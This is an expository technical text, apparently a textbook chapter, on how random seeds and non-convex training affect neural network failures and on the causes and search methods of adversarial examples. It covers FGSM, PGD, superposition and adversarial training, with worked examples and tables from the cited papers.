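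In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) trained each model with five random seeds and compared the probabilities the resulting runs assigned to the next token (a word or piece of a word). The predictions were most similar for frequent tokens and for function words such as "the". For rare tokens, they differed more at the end of training than at the start, even though the runs' average loss fell throughout. We would expect this if data constrain a network mainly where data are plentiful. Late in training, runs of the larger models became more similar again, while those of the smallest did not, but the largest model in the study had only 410 million weights.

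Scale alone may not remove the variation. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-weight model, and the differences remained substantial when only the starting weights varied. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of a smaller model's final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did, so either source of randomness was enough to produce most of the spread.

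Some random seeds produce worse models. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained eight transformers, the type of network behind current language models, changing only the starting weights and data order. Five converged to a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7 on held-out text. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, expressed roughly as a number of equally likely options, so lower is better. The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. These three runs can be identified from an ordinary test score, so they are a different problem from underspecification, in which the scores match.

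### Which inputs are fragile for every network

Bosman, Berger and colleagues measured how much a failure depends on the image and how much on the network. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, they took 12 existing MNIST networks and searched for each image's critical ε, the largest perturbation radius at which a verifier can still prove the network's answer correct. At much larger radii, some perturbation makes the network misclassify the image. They used up to 100 training images and 100 test images per network, excluding images the network already misclassified, and tested radii in steps of 0.002.

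An image's fragility depends partly on the network. If it depended only on the image, the rank correlation between any two networks would be 1. On training images, the correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.82, with an average of 0.55. Bosman and colleagues call the relationship generally strong, but the average on test images was only 0.39. Some images that were easy to disrupt for one network needed a considerably larger change for another, and the networks' wrong answers also differed.

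The 12 networks differed in architecture, and their test accuracies ranged from 75.7% to 99.6%, so these correlations do not isolate the effect of the seed. Correlations tended to be higher between networks with similar architectures. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) trained one architecture on MNIST with five seeds. The length of the change needed to fool a network varied less between seeds for one image than between images for one seed. This fits with Le and Cao's results, because a modest shift in these lengths can move many images across a fixed threshold at once.

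Networks can also resemble one another internally. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3 million weights from four different random seeds and found a very similar overall structure each time. A failure may therefore come from something every run learns or from something only one run happened to learn, and we cannot tell which from a single trained network.

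### How much of this comes from non-convexity

Underspecification doesn't require a non-convex loss. Suppose a linear model outputs w₁x1 + w₂x2, and the only training example is (1, 1) with right answer 1. The squared error is

(w₁ + w₂ − 1)²

The loss is convex, and every pair of weights that adds up to 1 is a global minimum. The loss always has the same slope with respect to each weight, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount and w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), while one that starts at (1, −1) ends at (1.5, −0.5). Both models fit the training example perfectly, but at the input (1, 0) the first outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 1.5.

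A strictly convex loss has at most one minimiser. Between any two points on its graph, the graph lies strictly below the line joining them. If there were two global minimisers, the loss at their midpoint would therefore be lower than at either, which is impossible. Adding a penalty λ(w₁² + w₂²) with λ > 0 makes the example strictly convex. The only minimiser is then w₁ = w₂ = 1/(2 + λ), and gradient descent with a suitable step size converges to it from every starting point.

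The seed no longer affects the result, but the data still contain no information about the input (1, 0). The penalty determines the output there, so one that penalised w₁ more heavily than w₂ would change it. Strict convexity therefore makes the failures the same in every run, but it doesn't make them fewer or easier to find.

D'Amour and colleagues also found underspecification in a network whose hidden layer is frozen at random weights. Training the output layer is then a convex problem, and the seed affects the result through the frozen weights. Non-convexity need not produce different failures either. The swapped settings θA and θB have a ridge between them but fail on the same inputs.

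In non-convex training, the starting point can affect how low the loss gets, as well as which of several equally good solutions training reaches. Oskin's three failed runs may be an example, though slow or unstable training could also explain them. Networks along a low-loss path between solutions can also have nearly the same loss but give different outputs on inputs away from the data.

None of these seed experiments measures how much of the variation comes from non-convexity. Le and Cao, for instance, stopped training at a chosen accuracy rather than at a minimum, and when a run stops early, its final weights depend on its starting weights even if the loss is strictly convex.

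### Disagreement as a warning of failure

If some failures are particular to one run, we can look for them by training several networks, called an ensemble, and comparing their answers. The members of an ensemble usually vote or average their outputs. When they disagree, we know at least one is wrong, even if we don't know the right answer. The two-neuron network and its mirror image disagree on every input that either one gets wrong.

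Language models show the same tendency in a weaker form. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested three seeds of a language model on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The seeds mostly agreed, and accuracy tended to be low on the few constructions where they disagreed more. One of these had an average accuracy of 75.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. This link is partly arithmetic, since models that are nearly always right can rarely disagree.

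*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) discusses withholding an answer whenever an equally good model would give a different one. The share of answers withheld then equals what the paper calls ambiguity, the share of inputs on which at least one competing model disagrees. In the reoffending data, 44% of people would get no prediction. A practical ensemble contains only a few of the competing models, so it misses some disagreements and withholds fewer answers.

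This method cannot detect failures that the networks share. θA and θB never disagree, although with c = 1.5 both fail on the same 14% of the square. Two of the ResNet-50 networks agree on 84.0% of the test images and give the same wrong answer on at least 8.1% of all test images, so both are wrong on at least 9.6% of the images on which they agree. Adding more networks to the ensemble might expose some of these errors, but they learn from the same photographs and labels. If a label is wrong throughout the data, or if a misleading background predicts it, changing the seed doesn't provide the information needed to correct the error. Some adversarial examples also fool several networks.

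One remedy is to train the members of an ensemble to differ, but it is hard to make the differences useful. Yunis (2026) tried several methods in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. A method that pushed the members towards different internal representations did better than an ordinary ensemble on images, but in language modelling none of the methods beat an ordinary ensemble on unfamiliar text. Agreement between networks is therefore weak evidence that they are right, and someone has to check a sample of the inputs on which they agree to learn how often they are wrong together.

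## The discovery of adversarial examples and the dispute over their cause

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, by deliberate search, so that a network gets it wrong. Such inputs rarely occur by chance, and some fool several separately trained networks at once. Simple classifiers with a convex training loss also have adversarial examples, so they can't all be explained by non-convex training leaving a network with poor weights. Researchers still disagree about what causes them in deep networks.

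### Evading spam filters and malware detectors

People were fooling classifiers on purpose well before deep learning. A simple spam filter gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message, so a spammer can get a message through by adding words that are common in ordinary mail. Researchers began analysing such attacks in about 2004. Biggio and colleagues (2013) automated them for nonlinear classifiers, including small neural networks. They used the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the input to modify a malicious PDF file until it passed as harmless. These attacks only had to preserve what the input does, so a spam message could look different as long as it still sold something.

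### How Szegedy and colleagues searched

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that image classifiers fail even after changes too small for a person to notice, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. Let x be an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, r the change added to it, and l a wrong label. They wanted the shortest r that makes the network answer l:

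minimise ‖r‖ subject to label(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

The label jumps from one value to another, so it has no useful gradient. They therefore replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

minimise μ·|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

The loss is low when the network favours the wrong label l. Increasing μ puts more weight on keeping the change small and less on lowering the loss. They solved this with L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates curvature from recent gradients, and varied μ to find a small change that still produced the label l.

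Szegedy and colleagues remark that the penalty method would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, but gives only an approximation for neural networks, whose loss is generally non-convex. They mean convexity in the input, not in the weights. The two-neuron example with c = 1.5 shows how a search can miss the nearest failure. At (0.05, 0.3) only the neuron with weights (1, 1) is on, so following the slope raises both inputs equally. The margin reaches zero at (0.625, 0.875), a distance of 0.81. All other failures close to that point are further from the start, so small adjustments cannot improve on it. But the margin is also zero at (0.75, 0.3), which is only 0.70 from the start. The distance such a search finds is therefore an upper bound on the distance to the nearest failure.

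### Distortion, noise and transfer

The search succeeded on every image they tried. They ran it on several MNIST classifiers, on the ImageNet classifier AlexNet, and on a network with about a billion weights trained on images from YouTube. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph in one set an ostrich. For AlexNet, the distortion averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, measured as the square root of the average squared change per pixel.

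The table gives the results for MNIST. The linear classifiers compute one weighted sum of the pixels for each digit and choose the digit with the highest sum. λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The last classifier is also linear, but it uses features from an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. The last column gives the average distortion that reduced accuracy on the training images to zero.

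| Classifier | Training error | Test error | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, λ = 0.01 | 10% | 9.4% | 0.1 |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 neurons | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 neurons | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.57% | 1.9% | 0.086 |

Random noise does far less damage. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in the two networks with hidden layers, even though it was well above the distortion that defeated them. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

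A linear score w·x shows why the direction of a change matters. A change with distortion s over n pixels has length s√n, so if it points along w, it moves the score by s√n·‖w‖. Independent noise of the same size moves the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of only s·‖w‖, because most of its effects cancel. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, the deliberate change moves the score by 28 times that standard deviation.

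Adversarial examples also transfer, meaning that images altered to fool one classifier sometimes fool another. The next table gives the error of four of the classifiers on images altered to fool each of them, and on noisy images.

| Images altered to fool | Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 100-neuron layers | 200-neuron layers | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 100% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
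| 100-neuron layers | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| 200-neuron layers | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder features | 23.4% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| None (noise, 0.1) | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| None (noise, 0.3) | 15.6% | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% |

Most of these rates are well above those for noise of standard deviation 0.1, but far below 100%. One reason they are not higher is that the search looks for the smallest change that fools one network. That change may be too small to fool another, even if it points in a harmful direction for both.

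A second experiment supports this reading. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same shape on each. Test images altered to fool the first network gave the second an error rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for noise of about the same size. Enlarging the same changes to a distortion of 0.1 raised the second network's error rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. The two networks had no training images in common, so their shared weaknesses must come from the task or from the way networks learn it.

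They also bounded how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change. ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so the bound for a ReLU layer is the most that its weights can stretch any vector. Leaving aside the normalisation layers, the bounds for the eight layers range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 790,000. A small enough product would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist, because a change that one layer stretches the most may reach the next layer in a direction that it stretches less.

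### Convex training does not prevent them

The linear classifiers in the first table have a convex training loss, and the penalty on large weights makes it strictly convex, so it has only one minimiser. Szegedy and colleagues trained all their MNIST models to convergence. A spurious local minimum therefore cannot explain why the linear classifier with the weakest penalty failed at an average distortion of 0.062, compared with 0.058 for the network with 100-neuron layers.

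The two numbers are not perfectly comparable. The search is only approximate for the network, so the network's true minimum distortion may be lower than 0.058. The linear classifier also has a higher test error, 7.4% compared with the network's 1.64%, which could explain its fragility.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, provide a case that avoids both problems. They trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST dataset. It misclassified 1.6% of the digits. When they changed each pixel by at most 0.25, in the worst possible direction, the error rose to 99%. A change of 0.25 is visible, but they note that the original pixels are nearly all black or white and that people can still read the altered digits easily.

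Logistic regression has adversarial examples even though its training loss is convex in the weights and its margin is linear, and therefore convex, in the input. So adversarial examples don't require non-convexity in either the weights or the input. Non-convexity in the input isn't sufficient to produce them either. In the two-neuron example with c = 2.5, the margin is non-convex, but the network doesn't fail on any input in the square.

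### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that if linear classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, deep networks may be vulnerable because they behave too much like linear ones. This contradicted the common view at the time that adversarial examples come from extreme non-linearity.

Suppose a classifier computes the score w·x from n inputs, and an attacker may change each input by at most ε. Changing input i by ηᵢ adds wᵢηᵢ to the score. This is largest when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, which adds ε|wᵢ|. If m is the average size of a weight, the total increase is

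ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. With weights of average size 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the score rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. By comparison, the margin of the cat photograph in the first section was 0.3. If every weight has size 0.01 and we choose the signs of the changes at random, the score typically moves by only about 0.03.

Under this formula, larger images are not necessarily more fragile. If we double an image's height and width by repeating each pixel, n becomes four times as large, but the classifier needs weights only a quarter as large to compute the same score, so the product εmn stays the same. The number of inputs matters when the added inputs carry new evidence, or when training gives them weight for other reasons.

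For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced w with the gradient of the loss with respect to the input:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient calculation, whereas the L-BFGS search needs many. It finds the worst-case perturbation exactly for logistic regression and approximately for a network. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it raised the error rate of a maxout network, which is also piecewise linear, to 89.4%, and the network's average confidence on these errors was 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the error rate of a convolutional maxout network was 87.15% with ε = 0.1.

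The linear account also offers an explanation of transfer. A harmful change only has to point roughly along the gradient, so adversarial examples fill broad regions instead of scattered pockets, and classifiers trained on similar data learn similar weights. When the maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial image made for the maxout network, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs near a learned centre, the figure was 54.3%. The similarity between classifiers makes ensembles a weak defence. The same paper reports that an ensemble of twelve maxout networks with different seeds misclassified 91.1% of images altered to fool the whole ensemble and 87.9% of those altered to fool just one member.

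Non-convex training may still play an indirect part, because the difficulty of optimisation steers designers towards networks that train successfully but are easy to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers favour ReLU and similar units because their nearly linear behaviour makes them easier to train. They also tested a shallow RBF network, which is more strongly non-linear. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in these mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. When they tried deeper models that were non-linear enough to resist attack, all ended with high error on the training set.

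### How linear networks are between an image and its altered copy

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested whether a network is linear over the distance that an attack covers. Their algorithm divides the line between two inputs into the exact pieces on which a piecewise linear network is linear. In the two-neuron example, the line from (−1, 0.5) to (1, 0.5) has three pieces. The margin is flat until x1 = −0.5, where the neuron with weights (1, 1) switches on. The margin then falls with slope −1 until x1 = 0.5, where the other neuron switches on, and with slope −2 after that. A gradient taken at x1 = 0 predicts the margin correctly only as far as x1 = 0.5.

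They compared the line from an image to its fast-gradient-sign copy with a line in a random direction. The line to the copy was divided into many linear pieces, so the two images did not lie in the same linear region. For ordinarily trained networks on one of their two data sets, the median image had 36% more pieces per unit of distance in the attack direction than in a random one, though for about a quarter of images the attack direction had slightly fewer. They also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line to its copy and found an average error of more than 250%.

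These results refute the claim that an image and its adversarial copy share a linear region, but they are less decisive against the broader argument. A gradient has thousands of components, and most of them can change a great deal while their combined effect along the attack direction keeps the same sign. The fast gradient sign method also works on most images, which would be unlikely if the first gradient were useless. Another of their findings counts against the slogan that networks are "too linear". Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance, so they were more linear near the data. Linearity alone doesn't make a network vulnerable, because a small perturbation has little effect on a linear function with small slopes. The problem is steepness in some directions, and the linear account doesn't explain why training produces it.

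### Patterns that predict well but break easily

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed that steep directions come from the data. Their paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, distinguishes between robust and non-robust features. Robust features still predict the label after a small change to the input. Non-robust features predict it on ordinary inputs, but a small change can reverse them.

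A calculation shows why a classifier would rely on such features. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and each of 10,000 inputs equals 0.02 times the label plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Any one input predicts the label barely better than chance. But the sum of all the inputs averages 200 times the label with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time. If an attacker shifts every input by 0.04 against the label, the average becomes −200 times the label and the accuracy falls to 2.3%. No classifier does better on the unaltered data than one that weights all the inputs equally, so perfect optimisation for accuracy on that data would produce this vulnerable classifier.

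To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that a network gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the image to match. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these images, and it classified unaltered images correctly far more often than chance. The small changes must therefore have contained features associated with cats in real images.

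This is strong evidence that adversarial changes are not meaningless noise, but weaker evidence that the fragile patterns exist in the data independently of any network. The first network's gradients produced the changes, so the new network may partly have learned to imitate the first. Along these lines, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the changes activate a mixture of useful internal features that interfere with one another, and that training on this mixture teaches a new network the useful parts.

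### Features that share dimensions

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, storing each feature as a direction in its activation space. In two dimensions, only two directions can be at right angles, so additional features must overlap with existing ones, and activating one changes the apparent strength of others. This causes little trouble when few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many in a harmful combination.

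A small example with four classes shows the mechanism. Each class has one input that measures the evidence for it, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network has to compress the four inputs into two numbers, so it represents classes 1 and 3 as opposite directions, and classes 2 and 4 as another opposite pair. The score of class 1 is then x1 − x3, and that of class 2 is x2 − x4. For the input (1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1), these scores are 0.9 and 0.7, and the network correctly chooses class 1. If we change each input by 0.06 to get (0.94, 0.86, 0.16, 0.04), the scores become 0.78 and 0.82, and the network chooses class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence. A network with four dimensions could compare 0.94 with 0.86 directly and choose correctly. Half of the change in the gap between the two scores came from inputs 3 and 4, which are irrelevant to the choice between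 classes 1 and 2.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained networks on a larger version of this task. If column i of the first weight matrix is vᵢ and the output weights for classes j and k are wⱼ and wₖ, the most efficient way to turn an answer of j into k changes each input in proportion to

vᵢ·(wₖ − wⱼ)

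They then attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps. The changes PGD found closely matched this formula, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. We would expect this on a task where such a network can compute the labelling rule exactly, but no one can guarantee that it can do so for photographs.

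In the same experiments, when the inputs were independent, networks with different seeds arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When Stevinson and colleagues made the inputs for neighbouring classes tend to occur together, the networks settled on nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. They conclude that correlations in the data determine how features overlap, and that this overlap determines which attacks networks share.

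The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues measured how an attack changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target, and compared this with how much the classes' weight vectors overlapped. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when they squeezed the last representation into two dimensions, but 0.16 with ten, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation. In networks without a narrow layer, the correlation was higher when a strong penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions the networks effectively used. It was 0.14 at 29 effective dimensions and 0.79 at six.

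Gorton and Lewis studied small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data led the networks to pack in more of them, which increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose as well. Training the networks on adversarial examples reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in ResNet18, an image classifier, so they relied on indirect signs. They used sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set. An ordinary image activated about 126 of these features in the last stage, while an image altered by a PGD attack activated about 351. This fits the superposition account, but other causes could also make attacks activate more features.

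Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects superposition with the fragile patterns described by Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi gave the same kind of small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training dropped all the weak features and kept all the strong ones at each of the four levels of rarity tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those levels. The set-up made this result likely, however, because a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, while at the highest level of rarity the attacker's budget is close to 1, enough to overwhelm it. The networks were also trained to reconstruct their inputs, not to classify them.

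### Changing the objective while keeping the optimiser perfect

Adversarial training adds altered copies of the training examples to the originals. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the loss on each image with the loss on its fast-gradient-sign version, and a maxout network's error on such attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This suggests that the original objective was at fault, although gradient descent was used in both cases and may not have reached the global minimum in either.

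Convex reformulations of two-layer networks remove that uncertainty. In *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024) replaced ReLU with a quadratic approximation, so the network's output is a quadratic function of its input. Training then becomes a convex problem, even if we score each example by its worst score over all input changes of length at most r.

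The worst score of a quadratic q is tractable because of a result called the S-procedure. To prove that q(Δ) ≥ w for every change Δ of length at most r, it is enough to find a number λ ≥ 0 such that, for all Δ without restriction,

q(Δ) − w ≥ λ(r² − ‖Δ‖²)

The right-hand side is never negative when Δ is within the limit, so q(Δ) is at least w there. For example, if q(Δ) = 1 − Δ² with a single input and r = 0.5, setting λ = 1 reduces the condition to 1 − w ≥ 0.25. The largest w that satisfies this is 0.75, the true minimum. The S-procedure guarantees that a suitable λ exists whenever the claim is true, even if q is non-convex, as it is here. For fixed training data, the condition is also convex in the unknowns of the reformulated training problem.

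Kuelbs and colleagues solved both the ordinary and the adversarial problem to high precision on a small data set of breast tumours. Both networks classified 99.3% of the unaltered test examples correctly. The table shows their accuracy under fast-gradient-sign attacks of increasing size.

| Largest change per input | Ordinary objective | Adversarial objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.4% | 86.4% |
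| 0.6 | 67.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.7 | 44.3% | 82.1% |
| 0.8 | 27.9% | 78.6% |
| 0.9 | 15.0% | 76.4% |

The difference comes from the objective, since neither network was stuck in a bad local minimum. Its size depends on the attack, and at 0.5 there is no difference. A stronger attack than a single gradient step might lower both columns. On a second data set, of radar signals, the gap was smaller, and the adversarial objective reduced accuracy on unaltered examples from 83.1% to 80.3%. On the tumour data, requiring robustness beyond about r = 2.3 made the network give every example the same answer, because the protected regions around examples of different classes overlapped.

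For ReLU networks, *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks* (Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) extended a method from *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* (2021). The resulting convex problem minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss and requires that no allowed change to a training example switches a neuron on or off. Changing each input by at most ε can move a neuron's weighted sum by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights, which is the growth term εmn again. The weighted sum on each training example must therefore be at least that far from zero.

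Results from Bai and colleagues show that the optimiser can matter as well, because non-convexity made their networks less robust than they could have been when adversarial training was gradient-based. On small images of birds and ships, an ordinary network trained by gradient descent classified 79.56% of unaltered images correctly, but only 45.60% after a PGD attack. Bai and colleagues report that convex adversarial training was more accurate than gradient-based adversarial training on both unaltered and attacked images. It also reached a lower value of the training objective, even though it minimised only an upper bound on that objective. The gradient-based runs sometimes oscillated.

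### Where the explanations still conflict

Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, while Stevinson and colleagues claim only that it is sufficient to cause them. The logistic regression on 3s and 7s favours the weaker claim. It learns a single direction in a space of 784 pixels, so it has no learned features in superposition, yet it still fails on 99% of the altered digits. Superposition could still be the main cause in networks that have to represent thousands of features.

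It is also unclear whether fragile patterns come from the data or from the networks that learn from it. If they are in the data, a network with enough capacity for every feature should still use them, because they reduce the average error. If they are mostly a side effect of compression, extra capacity should make the network more robust. Distinguishing these explanations would require controlling superposition in a realistic network without changing anything else, which Gorton and Lewis could not do.

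Researchers also do not know how much non-convex training adds to the vulnerability of deep networks. The convex experiments measure this only for two-layer networks on small problems, because exact convex training is impractical for deeper ones.

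## Searching for inputs that make a network fail

The L-BFGS search and the fast gradient sign method both look for a change to an input that makes a network do badly. For a network with trained weights θ, an input x with right answer y, and a perturbation radius ε, the general problem is to

maximise loss(f(x + δ; θ), y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The allowed changes form a box around x. We can also minimise the margin over the same box.

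### Why the search is non-convex

The search changes the input and keeps the weights fixed. In a linear classifier, the margin has the same slope at every input, so the fast gradient sign method finds the worst case exactly. In a ReLU network, the slope changes as the input moves because neurons switch on and off, so a direction that lowers the margin at one point may have no effect at another.

The two-neuron example is small enough to solve anyway. Its margin is a constant minus a convex function, so it always reaches its minimum over a box at a corner, and checking the four corners is enough. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the box would have 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, or about 10²³⁶. The margin of a deep network may not even have its minimum at a corner, because later layers both add and subtract the outputs of earlier ones.

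### Projected gradient descent

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start at a random point in the box.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every coordinate by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a coordinate has left the box, move it back to the nearest edge. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, and stop if the network gives a wrong answer.
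6. If it never does, start again from a new random point.

In the two-neuron example with c = 1.5, suppose the allowed region is the whole square and the step size is 0.4. The search starts at (−0.2, 0.6), where the margin is 1.1. Only the neuron with weights (1, 1) is on there, so the search raises both inputs and reaches (0.2, 1), where the margin is 0.3. The next step would lead to (0.6, 1.4), which the projection moves back to (0.6, 1). The margin there is −0.1, so the search has found a failure.

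A search that starts at (−0.6, 0.2) never moves, because the gradient there is zero. The two weighted sums are −0.4 and −0.8, so both neurons output zero, and they still do after any small change to the input. The same happens wherever x1 is less than −|x2|, a triangle that covers a quarter of the square. From the rest of the square, PGD ends up on the edge x1 = 1, where the margin is −0.5.

One random start therefore fails a quarter of the time, and five independent starts all fail with probability (1/4)⁵, or about 0.001. But we can calculate this only because we know the network. If the flat part covered 99% of the region, five starts would all fail 95% of the time. With c = 2.5 they would always fail, because there would be no failing input to find.

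A failed search is therefore evidence that the failure set is empty, but not proof. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the same search would succeed if failures existed, which we usually don't know. To test verifiers, some researchers build networks with counterexamples that PGD misses.

### Many peaks of similar height

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that PGD reached similar losses from different starting points, despite the many places it could get stuck. They started PGD from 100,000 random points in the box around each of five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, and ran it until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. This held for ordinary networks and for networks trained to resist attacks, though the latter had much lower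 losses.

The searches ended at different points, about as far apart as we would expect random points in the box to be. The loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between two end points, but stayed well above the loss at a random point. So the landscape had many separate peaks of similar height. Searches in the two-neuron example can also end at different points, at (1, 1), (1, −1) or anywhere between them, always with a margin of −0.5, but no dip separates these points.

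Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would find much higher peaks than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD would resist all such attacks. The clustering supports this, since it shows that typical runs reach about the same loss. But it doesn't rule out isolated, much higher peaks, which Mądry and colleagues acknowledge may exist.

If PGD reaches a higher peak from a share p of the starting points in the box, 100,000 random starts all miss it with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.00003. So the experiment is good evidence against higher peaks that PGD would reach from more than about 0.003% of the box. But a region can be wide and still fill much less of the box than that. With 784 pixels, a box half as wide in every direction fills only one part in 10²³⁶ of the original.

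Restarts also found more failures, despite the clustering. The table shows the accuracy of an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks, with ε = 0.3.

| Search | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

The network is the same in every row, but the first search missed more than half of the failures that the last one found.

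Ordinary networks are much easier to attack, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) suggest a geometric reason in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started from images of random noise and followed the gradient until a CIFAR-10 network gave a chosen class more than 90% confidence. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A set of images that nearly fills the space passes close to almost every image, so a small change is usually enough to reach it. Across 18 networks, lower-dimensional sets correlated with greater robustness, though training for robustness might itself reduce their dimension.

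### Training against the search

Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images altered by a single gradient step. Mądry and colleagues restated adversarial training as one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average over examples of [ the largest loss(f(x + δ; θ), y) over allowed δ ]

The inner problem is the attacker's search and the outer one is training. In practice, each training step first runs PGD on every image in the batch, then updates the weights by ordinary gradient descent on the altered images.

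This update might not lower the worst-case loss, because the worst δ changes when the weights do. Under Danskin's theorem, we can treat the worst δ as fixed when differentiating smooth functions. Suppose a margin is w(1 + δ), with w positive and |δ| at most 0.5. The worst δ is −0.5, so the worst margin is 0.5w, and its slope with respect to w is 0.5. Fixing δ at −0.5 before differentiating gives the same slope. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to ReLU networks, which aren't smooth, or to PGD, which may miss the worst δ, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

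On CIFAR-10, the resulting network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of images altered by 20 steps of PGD with ε = 8/255. The same architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered images with ordinary training. Network size also affected whether training against PGD worked. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks this way, the networks gave every image the same label, even though ordinary training on the same data worked.

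If PGD misses the worst change, training lowers a loss that is smaller than the true worst-case loss. Training against proved bounds avoids this by lowering an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The gap can be wide when the search is weak. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against single gradient steps with a large ε learned to handle those particular images but had no resistance to PGD. Faster versions of adversarial training still have a similar problem, called catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness suddenly collapses during training. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a leading fast method avoided this collapse in only about half of its runs without a safeguard, and in all four runs with one.

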